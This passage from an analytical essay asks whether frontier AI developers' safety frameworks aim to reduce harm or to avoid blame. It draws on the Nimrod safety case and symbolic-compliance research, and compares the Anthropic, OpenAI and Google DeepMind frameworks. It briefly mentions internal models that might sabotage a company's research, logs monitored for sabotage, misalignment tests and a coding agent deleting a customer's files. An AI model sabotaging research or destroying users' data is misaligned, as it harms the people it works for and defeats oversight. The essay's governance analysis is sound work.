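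The oil industry's plan for spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, is one of Clarke's main cases. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the oil terminal there, had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Alyeska's response barge was out of service, and the equipment took more than twice that long to arrive. The main problem, though, was that no one had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill of that size in open water.

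Clarke didn't think the planners were necessarily lying. They often reasoned by analogy, treating a huge spill as a bigger version of the small ones they had cleaned up, or the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident as similar to evacuations for storms. A useful test of a plan is therefore whether it is based on relevant experience. Clarke chose cases where nobody had that experience, so the book explains how fantasy documents come about but can't show how common they are.

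A document that reassures the public is more useful to an organisation if it also persuades a judge. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how this can happen. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about how employers should comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers filled the gap with visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination rules and equal-opportunity offices. As these measures spread, they came to look like what the law required. Symbolic compliance occurs when such measures signal obedience without changing the conduct the law was aimed at.

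For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues coded a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of a policy or grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it worked. Employers had therefore helped to define the standard by which courts later judged them. This is the most systematic evidence on how paperwork comes to replace the thing it describes. However, it concerns discrimination, which courts often have to infer from indirect evidence, whereas after an explosion it is at least clear that something went wrong.

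Paperwork can also drift away from safety without any regulator or judge. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of what it is for. The critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists the paper's four kinds of safety work:

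| Kind | What people do |
|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that the organisation values safety and achieves it |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders |
| Administrative | Set rules and follow them |
| Physical | Change the workplace to make it safer |

Only physical safety work changes the danger directly. The others might change it indirectly, if a rule makes someone behave differently or an outsider spots a fault.

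Observation of safety professionals suggests that the indirect kinds of safety work dominate. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that these professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, while their organisations made physical changes hard for them. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The professionals often couldn't say what a given task was meant to achieve. Close observation is good evidence of what people did at work, but it doesn't show whether workplaces with more paperwork have more injuries. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain of safety science's lack of empirical progress.

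Regulators can encourage the same habits. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session for the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, Rae and Provan asked inspectors what evidence they had that regulating a company's management systems affects its frontline work. An inspector who reviews only the systems will reward companies for having good systems.

### The Nimrod safety case

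On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. Haddon-Cave (2013) wrote in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic fire suppression, where the crew could not reach it. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died.

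After a two-year investigation for the government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, entered a bay in the fuselage and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. Engineers had created this danger in three steps, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, adding a connected duct in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no part failed, which would mean that the aircraft was working as designed and the design was unsafe.

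A safety case should have caught this. Regulations introduced in 2002 required one for every military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturers, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The job took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

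The finished safety case contained basic errors about the bay where the fire started. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, describes these errors in its manual.

| Subject | According to the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | Detection and suppression systems reduced the danger | Neither existed there |
| Use of the hot pipe | Only while starting the engines | Routinely throughout the flight |
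| Insulation on the pipework | Kept surfaces cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| Leaks from a fuel coupling | Once in a million flying hours | 30 a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew the Nimrod could have corrected the second row, and anyone who maintained it could have corrected the fourth. But the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, hadn't been involved in the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. The full version could be read only at a single computer terminal at a BAE site.

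BAE also hadn't finished the work. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, records that the company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much was outstanding. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of the reports. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

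Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that preparing it with proper care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. He held BAE and the ministry's team substantially responsible, and QinetiQ partly responsible. He singled out ten people for significant criticism, including two former heads of military logistics who had overseen years of cuts and reorganisation.

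Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so writing the safety case seemed like documenting what they already knew. This was complacency rather than fear of blame, and he found the underlying problems to be "structure, culture, and procedure, not indifference". BAE's concealment looks more like blame avoidance, but a wish to finish the contract would explain it just as well. The Nimrod episode fits Rae and Provan's account better than Power's, since people worked to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe without asking whether it was.

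The safety document also failed to protect the organisations that produced it. A weak safety document is useful as a defence only if nobody examines it closely, and this one gave Haddon-Cave a detailed record of what each organisation had missed.

The same weaknesses appeared in other safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained of "paper safety" and listed twelve common faults. Consultants padded documents to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Authors argued that a system was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, and auditors checked only the process, ignoring the substance. He pointed out that witnesses at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had made similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier.

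That makes it unlikely that Nimrod was a one-off. But inquiries only follow disasters, so nobody writes a public report when a safety case leads an engineer to find and fix a flaw. These inquiries can therefore show how safety cases fail, but not how often.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, rename them "risk cases", and have them written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also endorsed advice from two York University researchers that the author should argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and should identify what still needs fixing. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority still requires safety cases and regards them as good practice, but warns in its manual that having one doesn't reduce risk unless people act on what it reveals.

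### When self-protection improves conduct

Hood argues that blame can be useful because it helps to pin down who is responsible, and that some ways of avoiding it are better than others. The Nimrod case supports this. Three organisations shared the safety case, and each could assume that another had checked it. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's rules and committees had become so complicated that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. If one named official had known in advance that they would be blamed for a missed hazard, they might at least have read the reports, in which case fear of blame would have made the aircraft safer.

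It could also have made people hide mistakes, as many of the Israeli doctors said they did. Haddon-Cave's answer was a "just culture", in which people are accountable for what they do but can report errors without expecting punishment for every one. Such a culture is hard to run because people have to trust, before they report an error, that managers will treat it fairly.

Handing a decision to someone else to avoid blame can also be useful. The commission on military bases protected members of Congress from blame and closed bases that they had been unable to close themselves. Voters lost some accountability, but they got a decision that most of their representatives thought was right.

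Surgery has some of the best data on written procedures. Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Staff had to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

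When a government effectively made the checklist compulsory, the results were much less impressive. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals adopted it. The hospitals reported using it almost every time. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance. This may be partly because Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent in the first place. Some staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The Ontario data can't settle which explanation is right, because a ticked box doesn't show whether the conversation happened.

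Offices that begin as symbols can also gain real influence, and there is good evidence that some have. Edelman recognised in 1992 that people hired to run an equal-opportunity office may come to believe in its purpose and push for it from inside. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared the diversity of their managers before and after they adopted various programmes. Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers, which are easy to point to in court, had the least effect. The broadest gains came after employers made particular people responsible for progress, through a dedicated staff position, a committee or a plan with goals. Training and the other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had done this.

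Employers that created such posts may have been more committed to diversity from the start. The researchers followed the same workplaces for three decades, so they could account for differences between workplaces that stayed constant, but not for an employer that became more serious about diversity in the same year it appointed someone.

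## What signs would tell the two purposes apart?

A safety framework, like an equal-opportunity office, looks much the same from the outside whether or not the company that set it up wants it to work. To judge its purpose, an outsider has to look for things that a company trying to reduce harm would do more often than one trying to avoid blame.

Suppose there are only two kinds of developer, one that cares only about reducing harm and one that cares only about avoiding blame. Real companies mix the two, but the simple case shows how the evidence works. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a company is the harm-reducing kind after someone has seen it act:

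odds after = odds before × (how often harm-reducing companies act this way ÷ how often blame-avoiding ones do)

The percentages below are invented.

| What the company does | Harm-reducing companies | Blame-avoiding companies | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| Volunteers a failure nobody else knew about | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| Volunteers no such failure | 60% | 90% | 2 to 3 |

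In this example, publishing a framework doesn't change the probability that a company is harm-reducing, because both kinds of company publish equally often. Voluntarily disclosing a failure that outsiders didn't know about raises that probability from 50% to 80%. Staying silent lowers it only to 40%, because most harm-reducing companies also stay silent.

Most visible acts, like publishing a framework, are cheap. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states that a signal separates good senders from bad ones only if imitating it costs a bad sender at least as much as the better reputation is worth. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a developer. A developer trying to avoid blame and one trying to reduce harm would then both write a safety report that costs $5 million. Neither would accept an $80 million delay for reputation alone, but the harm-reducing developer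 might still accept it for the extra testing.

A 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can pay up front, for example by building large testing facilities, or take on a cost that continues for years, such as long-term verification. It can also make an investment it may later recover, such as research into models whose workings are easier to understand. The last is probably the weakest evidence of concern for safety, since the company may be investing for profit.

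### Eight signs

| Sign | A blame-avoiding developer | A harm-reducing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific commitments | Promises "appropriate" measures | Names a limit and a consequence, so that others can see it fail |
| Searching tests | Stops once the model has passed | Pays people to break the model, and keeps looking after release |
| Damaging disclosures | Admits what others are about to reveal | Also reports failures that outsiders couldn't have found |
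| Attention to the largest harms | Concentrates on harms that victims can trace to it | Concentrates on the worst harms, including those from models that only its staff use |
| Early costs | Spends heavily after an incident | Accepts delays and lost sales before anything has gone wrong |
| Revisions to the rules | Loosens a rule just before it would block a release | Changes rules when the evidence changes, in either direction |
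| Power to stop a release | Asks a safety officer for advice | Lets someone outside the product teams say no |
| Spending | Pays mainly for reports, reviews and legal advice | Pays mainly for monitoring, security and other controls |

Each of these has other possible explanations, and some are much easier to observe than others.

### Promises, tests and admissions

A company that promises "appropriate measures" is easy to defend, because nobody can show that it broke the promise. If it promises never to release a model above a stated level of risk, a future plaintiff can quote that promise against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. But developers may leave those numbers out because they don't know how to estimate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier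 Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company that promises little in public may also have stronger processes in private. Some specific promises, such as a deadline for publishing a report, hardly matter for safety.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. It adds that competition leaves testers less time to attack the model. Because this is largely an argument about incentives, outsiders have reason to check whether a particular company wrote down in advance which result would stop the release, and whether it rewards testers more for finding problems or for finishing on time.

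The way a company explains a bad result can also show which purpose its framework serves. Haddon-Cave repeated the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about the "apologetic safety case", which runs along the lines of "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Whoever writes such a case avoids an uncomfortable truth to spare the developer an expensive redesign.

People can run weak tests in good faith. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, like Haddon-Cave, has criticised authors who start by presuming that a system is safe. Such authors tend to look for evidence that they are right, which Leveson calls confirmation bias. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that reassure people without justification. *The Watchtower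 Imperative* offers a mundane cause: a developer's own testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine and may not think of what a child would do.

A developer that only wants to clear a model for release can stop looking for harms once the model has launched. The same paper cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US medical regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. If such plans are normally missing for medical devices, an AI developer's lack of one is weak evidence of its motive.

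Disclosure looks like a better sign, but companies can have a selfish reason to confess. Psychologists call admitting a wrong before anyone else reveals it "stealing thunder". *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about an imaginary politician or doctor. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read that the politician's team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. Across the six experiments, wrongdoers seemed more trustworthy and credible if they explained why they were confessing or how they had found the problem, even when they did nothing to put it right.

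The benefit of admitting bad news may depend on a company's reputation. In three experiments, Fennis and Stroebe (*Softening the blow*, 2013) found that companies with a poor reputation suffered much less damage if they revealed bad news themselves. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who revealed it. The least trusted AI developers may therefore benefit most from disclosing bad news before others do.

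These experiments mainly compare confession with exposure by someone else. If no outsider could have discovered the fact, the company's alternative is to keep quiet, which usually damages it less than confessing. Revealing such a fact is therefore much stronger evidence that the company wants to reduce harm. However, companies can rarely be certain that a fact will stay hidden, because employees leak information and courts can order companies to hand over documents.

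*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, reports that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. They then keep investigators' findings secret to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so nobody else can learn from them. The evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks, but AI developers would face much the same incentive for secrecy.

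Withholding information can also protect the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more disclosure but acknowledges that details of safeguards could help attackers, and that rivals might race harder if they learned how much computing power a company devotes to AI research. A developer could instead let outside evaluators decide what to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an option in which these evaluators work inside the company and keep editorial control of their report, while the company has a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for sensitive information to be removed. A developer that accepts those terms can no longer choose which embarrassing facts are published.

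### Which harms, and when

A company worried about blame will pay more attention to harms people can trace to it, such as a chatbot's false accusation against a named person, than to a biological attack by someone who had consulted several companies' models.

Models that only a company's own staff use are a particularly good test of a framework's purpose. No customers can complain about them, and outsiders may not know they exist, but the models could still sabotage the company's research or be stolen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that developers publish how these models score on tests for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It also recommends that developers disclose whether they have tried to break their own safeguards.

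What a developer does about the largest harms is better evidence of its purpose than how often it mentions them. It might talk a lot about catastrophe because this makes its product sound powerful, or it might reasonably concentrate on smaller harms because they are already happening and it knows how to prevent them.

Spending on safety before an incident is better evidence of a developer's purpose than spending afterward, when both kinds of developer will spend because people are watching. American prosecutors look for something similar when deciding how to treat a company accused of a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to find out whether a company's system for obeying the law is just a "paper program", and one of its questions is whether the company manages risk proactively or reactively.

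Companies may also accept early costs for commercial reasons. Better security stops rivals from stealing a model, and a company that is short of computing power may limit access to a new model anyway. The most convincing cost would be one with no business purpose, such as holding back a finished product for further tests while a competitor launched.

### Rules, vetoes and budgets

A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. If it loosens the rule shortly before the rule would have blocked a release, and doesn't say why, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious.

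Changes to definitions are easier to miss. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that quality staff at the Kennedy Space Center and a contractor return to the industry's standard definition of stray debris and abandon "statistically deceptive" alternatives such as "processing debris". An AI developer could likewise report fewer incidents by defining "incident" more narrowly.

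The first rules for a new technology are bound to be wrong in places, and a company that learns from experience will loosen some of them. The U.S. Department of Justice treats revisions based on lessons learned as a point in a company's favour. It is a good sign if the company gives its reasons for the changes and sometimes tightens a rule to its own disadvantage.

The *Columbia* board also wanted to change who made decisions. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and have sole power to waive technical requirements. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

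For an AI developer, the equivalent is a person or committee outside the product teams who has the power to stop a release and can use it without harm to their pay or career. A job title doesn't show that anyone has this power. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether concerns from compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal. If an AI company has never stopped a release, its safety officer may be powerless, or its engineers may fix problems early because they know the officer could say no. Outsiders would learn more from a few releases that the officer delayed or changed than from an organisation chart.

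Budgets can show whether a company has a "Paperwork Culture". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses this term for a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Prosecutors similarly ask whether a company's tools for finding market opportunities are much better than its tools for detecting risks, and whether it has refused requests for resources from its compliance staff.

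Outsiders can rarely see these figures, and the categories overlap, since a monitoring log is both a document and a control. High spending on controls can also mislead, because it may only mean that they need a lot of expensive computing power.

### When companies know what to imitate

Publishing a list of signs makes them easier to fake. The Justice Department's questions are public, so companies can prepare their answers years before a prosecutor asks. Suppose blame-avoiding developers learn that people admire companies for volunteering their failures, and start doing so 30% of the time instead of 10%. If the odds that a developer is trying to avoid harm started out even, an admission would then raise them to only four to three, instead of four to one. These developers could also admit only failures that are slightly embarrassing but harmless.

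AI may make some signals easier to fake, and polished safety reports seem an obvious candidate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* models senders who can buy AI help. At some prices, a weaker sender buys it while a stronger one, who would save less, keeps working by hand. Imitation then becomes easier for the weaker sender, and both may end up sending the same signal.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "safetywashing" for disclosures and scores that make an organisation look safe without making it much safer, which is close to symbolic compliance. But some measures taken for appearance are still useful. If a company delays a release by three months only to look careful, its testers still have three more months to find dangers. Controls are more robust signs than documents because a developer that wants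 to show real safeguards has to install them.

The signs may not be independent evidence, because the same safety-minded executive or skilled communications team could produce more than one of them. If two signs each favour the harm-reducing explanation by four to one and are independent, together they turn even odds into sixteen to one. But if every company that shows the first sign also shows the second, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at four to one.

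*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if developers' model descriptions, usage policies and licences had to agree. Such a requirement should expose contradictions, although one legal department could easily write all three documents to match.

Even honest signs might conflict, because people in a company have different aims. *How to tell the crisis* describes a well-established tension between lawyers and crisis teams. Crisis managers recommend quick and full disclosure, while organisations often hesitate because they fear the legal and social consequences. A company may publish a frank report one month because it followed the crisis team's advice, and a vague one the next because it followed the lawyers'. The signs are therefore better evidence about particular decisions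 than about a company's character.

Outsiders can't use these signs to tell the two purposes apart when blame closely follows harm, as when a coding agent deletes a customer's files. They will learn more from how a company handles dangers that are enormous, slow or hard to trace.

### Does the purpose matter?

People injured by an AI system have little reason to care what its developer intended. A selfish company with good safeguards is better for them than a sincere one with bad safeguards. Where outsiders can measure harm directly, they should do that and worry less about motives.

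For catastrophes, a developer's track record mostly can't show whether its framework was built to avoid blame or to avoid harm. If a careless developer runs a 1% risk of disaster with every release, there is still about a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten releases, and its record then looks the same as a careful developer's. A good programme can also fail, and the U.S. Department of Justice allows prosecutors to give credit for a good compliance programme that did not prevent an offence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective, because effectiveness is very hard to measure.

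The best reason to care about purpose is that the way a company is set up may predict what it will do in new situations. A company organised around avoiding blame will be careful where it expects scrutiny, but it has less reason to be careful about a new danger that no rule covers and no court has considered.

Banks provide some evidence for this. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, mostly from public filings. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls in their share prices on their worst days during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and a smaller share of their loans went bad. Ellul and Yerramilli reasoned that the scores should have had no connection with risk if banks had appointed risk managers without real power just to satisfy supervisors.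 They also cite research on mortgage lenders, which found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

A cautious culture could explain both the powerful risk managers and the smaller losses. Banks in general strengthened their risk management after Russia's 1998 financial crisis, but those that had been most exposed to large losses that year still had weaker risk management than the others over the following decade. This pattern is consistent with a lasting difference in culture. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that changes in the banks' appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, though they thought the two explanations were very hard to separate.

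That difficulty hardly matters to someone trying to predict which AI developer will behave well, because a sign of a careful culture is useful even if the sign itself prevents nothing. It matters much more to a regulator. If the banks' culture protected them, and not their risk officers, forcing a careless company to appoint a risk officer might change very little.

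## What do the frameworks bind companies to do?

Some of these signs are visible in the frameworks themselves, which show how specific a company's commitments are, who can stop a release, and how the rules have changed. The most detailed attempt to assess the frameworks so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management in AI.

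Its researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept at most. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered it in an exemplary way. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and divided them into four groups that counted equally.

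Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision in the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
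| Treating risks, through safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Risk analysis was the weakest area, since even the best provisions combined scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Almost none described how it would find kinds of risk not already on its list. Governance had the best individual provisions, but few companies had adopted them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated executive risk officer.

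SaferAI concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. SaferAI thought the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

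The scores are low partly because the bar was deliberately set high. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that people at SaferAI helped to write, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The scores measure what a company promises, not whether the promised process is any good, so a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. That helps explain why Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, while on a rival scorecard that also covered research and conduct, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

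A company might use vague wording whether it wants to avoid blame or avoid harm, and it has more reason to do so now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Examining the frameworks' actual wording helps show which purpose they serve.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, dated July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still linked to the 2025 announcement when it classified Astra as Critical in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated April 2026.

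In the table, a commitment is checkable if an outsider, or an auditor with access, could tell whether the company had kept it, and discretionary if that is left to the company's own judgement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model is too dangerous? | The chief executive and a safety officer make "the ultimate determination" (discretionary) | Internal leaders use "holistic judgment" (discretionary) | The company makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (discretionary) |
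| What must happen then? | It must "maintain or improve" its existing protections against weapons misuse (partly checkable) | It must "halt further development" at Critical (partly checkable) | It must meet a higher security standard for misuse risks (checkable by an auditor) |
| What lets the company depart from the rule? | It need not delay once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" (discretionary) | It may relax safeguards if a rival is careless, but must "publicly acknowledge" this (partly checkable) | Its 2025 text included phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" (discretionary) |

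All three companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed one. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

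The phrase about risk acceptability comes from Google DeepMind (2025), a post explaining the previous version of the company's framework. Outside experts take part "where required or appropriate", according to the company's *Frontier safety* page.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Its oversight trust can also ask for a review at any time, so the trust is the closest thing in the policy to an independent check.

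The first condition became important in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated the previous day, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. But the duty to get an outside review depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold, so the wording leaves it unclear whether an announcement like this one triggers that duty.

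OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the firmest in any of these documents. The company must stop developing such a model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". An employee or auditor could check whether work had stopped. However, OpenAI also writes the standard for resuming work. Read literally, the rule requires the company only to specify the safeguards, though another part of the framework requires them to be working during development.

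OpenAI's safeguards for High models must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but OpenAI doesn't give a number for "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 text clearly better than the previous version but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic has two lists, one of its own plans and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Under the industry list, a developer whose models could greatly speed up AI research should have a strong argument that even thieves backed by a major state couldn't use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive couldn't get around its internal controls. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to this list unilaterally. Its own plans for such models include ambitious security research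 and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of sabotage. These are real controls, but Anthropic is promising to do certain work without promising that it will reach a certain level of safety.

Some of that work is easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters, by January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounty results from April to September. Anthropic graded its own work and describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Even so, this target is far more specific than "sufficiently minimize", and it concerns a safeguard rather than a document.

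Google DeepMind's latest revision mixes vague and verifiable commitments. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added an earlier warning level that triggers a "proportionate" response, which could mean almost anything. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to include protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, which an auditor could verify.

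OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents these conditions as limits on how OpenAI would respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI reasons that one company's safeguards can do less to protect the world once a dangerous system is widely available.

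Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. Because attackers can use the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 60% adds little danger, and 60% is still more protective than 50%. The clause prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the weakest, but the company with the weakest safeguards determines how far OpenAI may lower its own. If the rival later withdrew its model, attackers would turn to OpenAI's, and the clause does not explicitly require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards.

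The duty to announce a change is the most useful of the four conditions because an outsider can check it. But the OpenAI committee also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release. That part of the framework doesn't require an announcement, so OpenAI could take a careless rival into account without using the clause.

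Anthropic's policy also depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay the model.

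That leaves out a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. In such a race, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead mainly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of those competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. SaferAI warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

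Anthropic can also change the policy if its board approves the revision after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. A commitment in the policy therefore binds Anthropic only until its board decides otherwise.

### The promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models got ahead of its safety measures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and that commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did.

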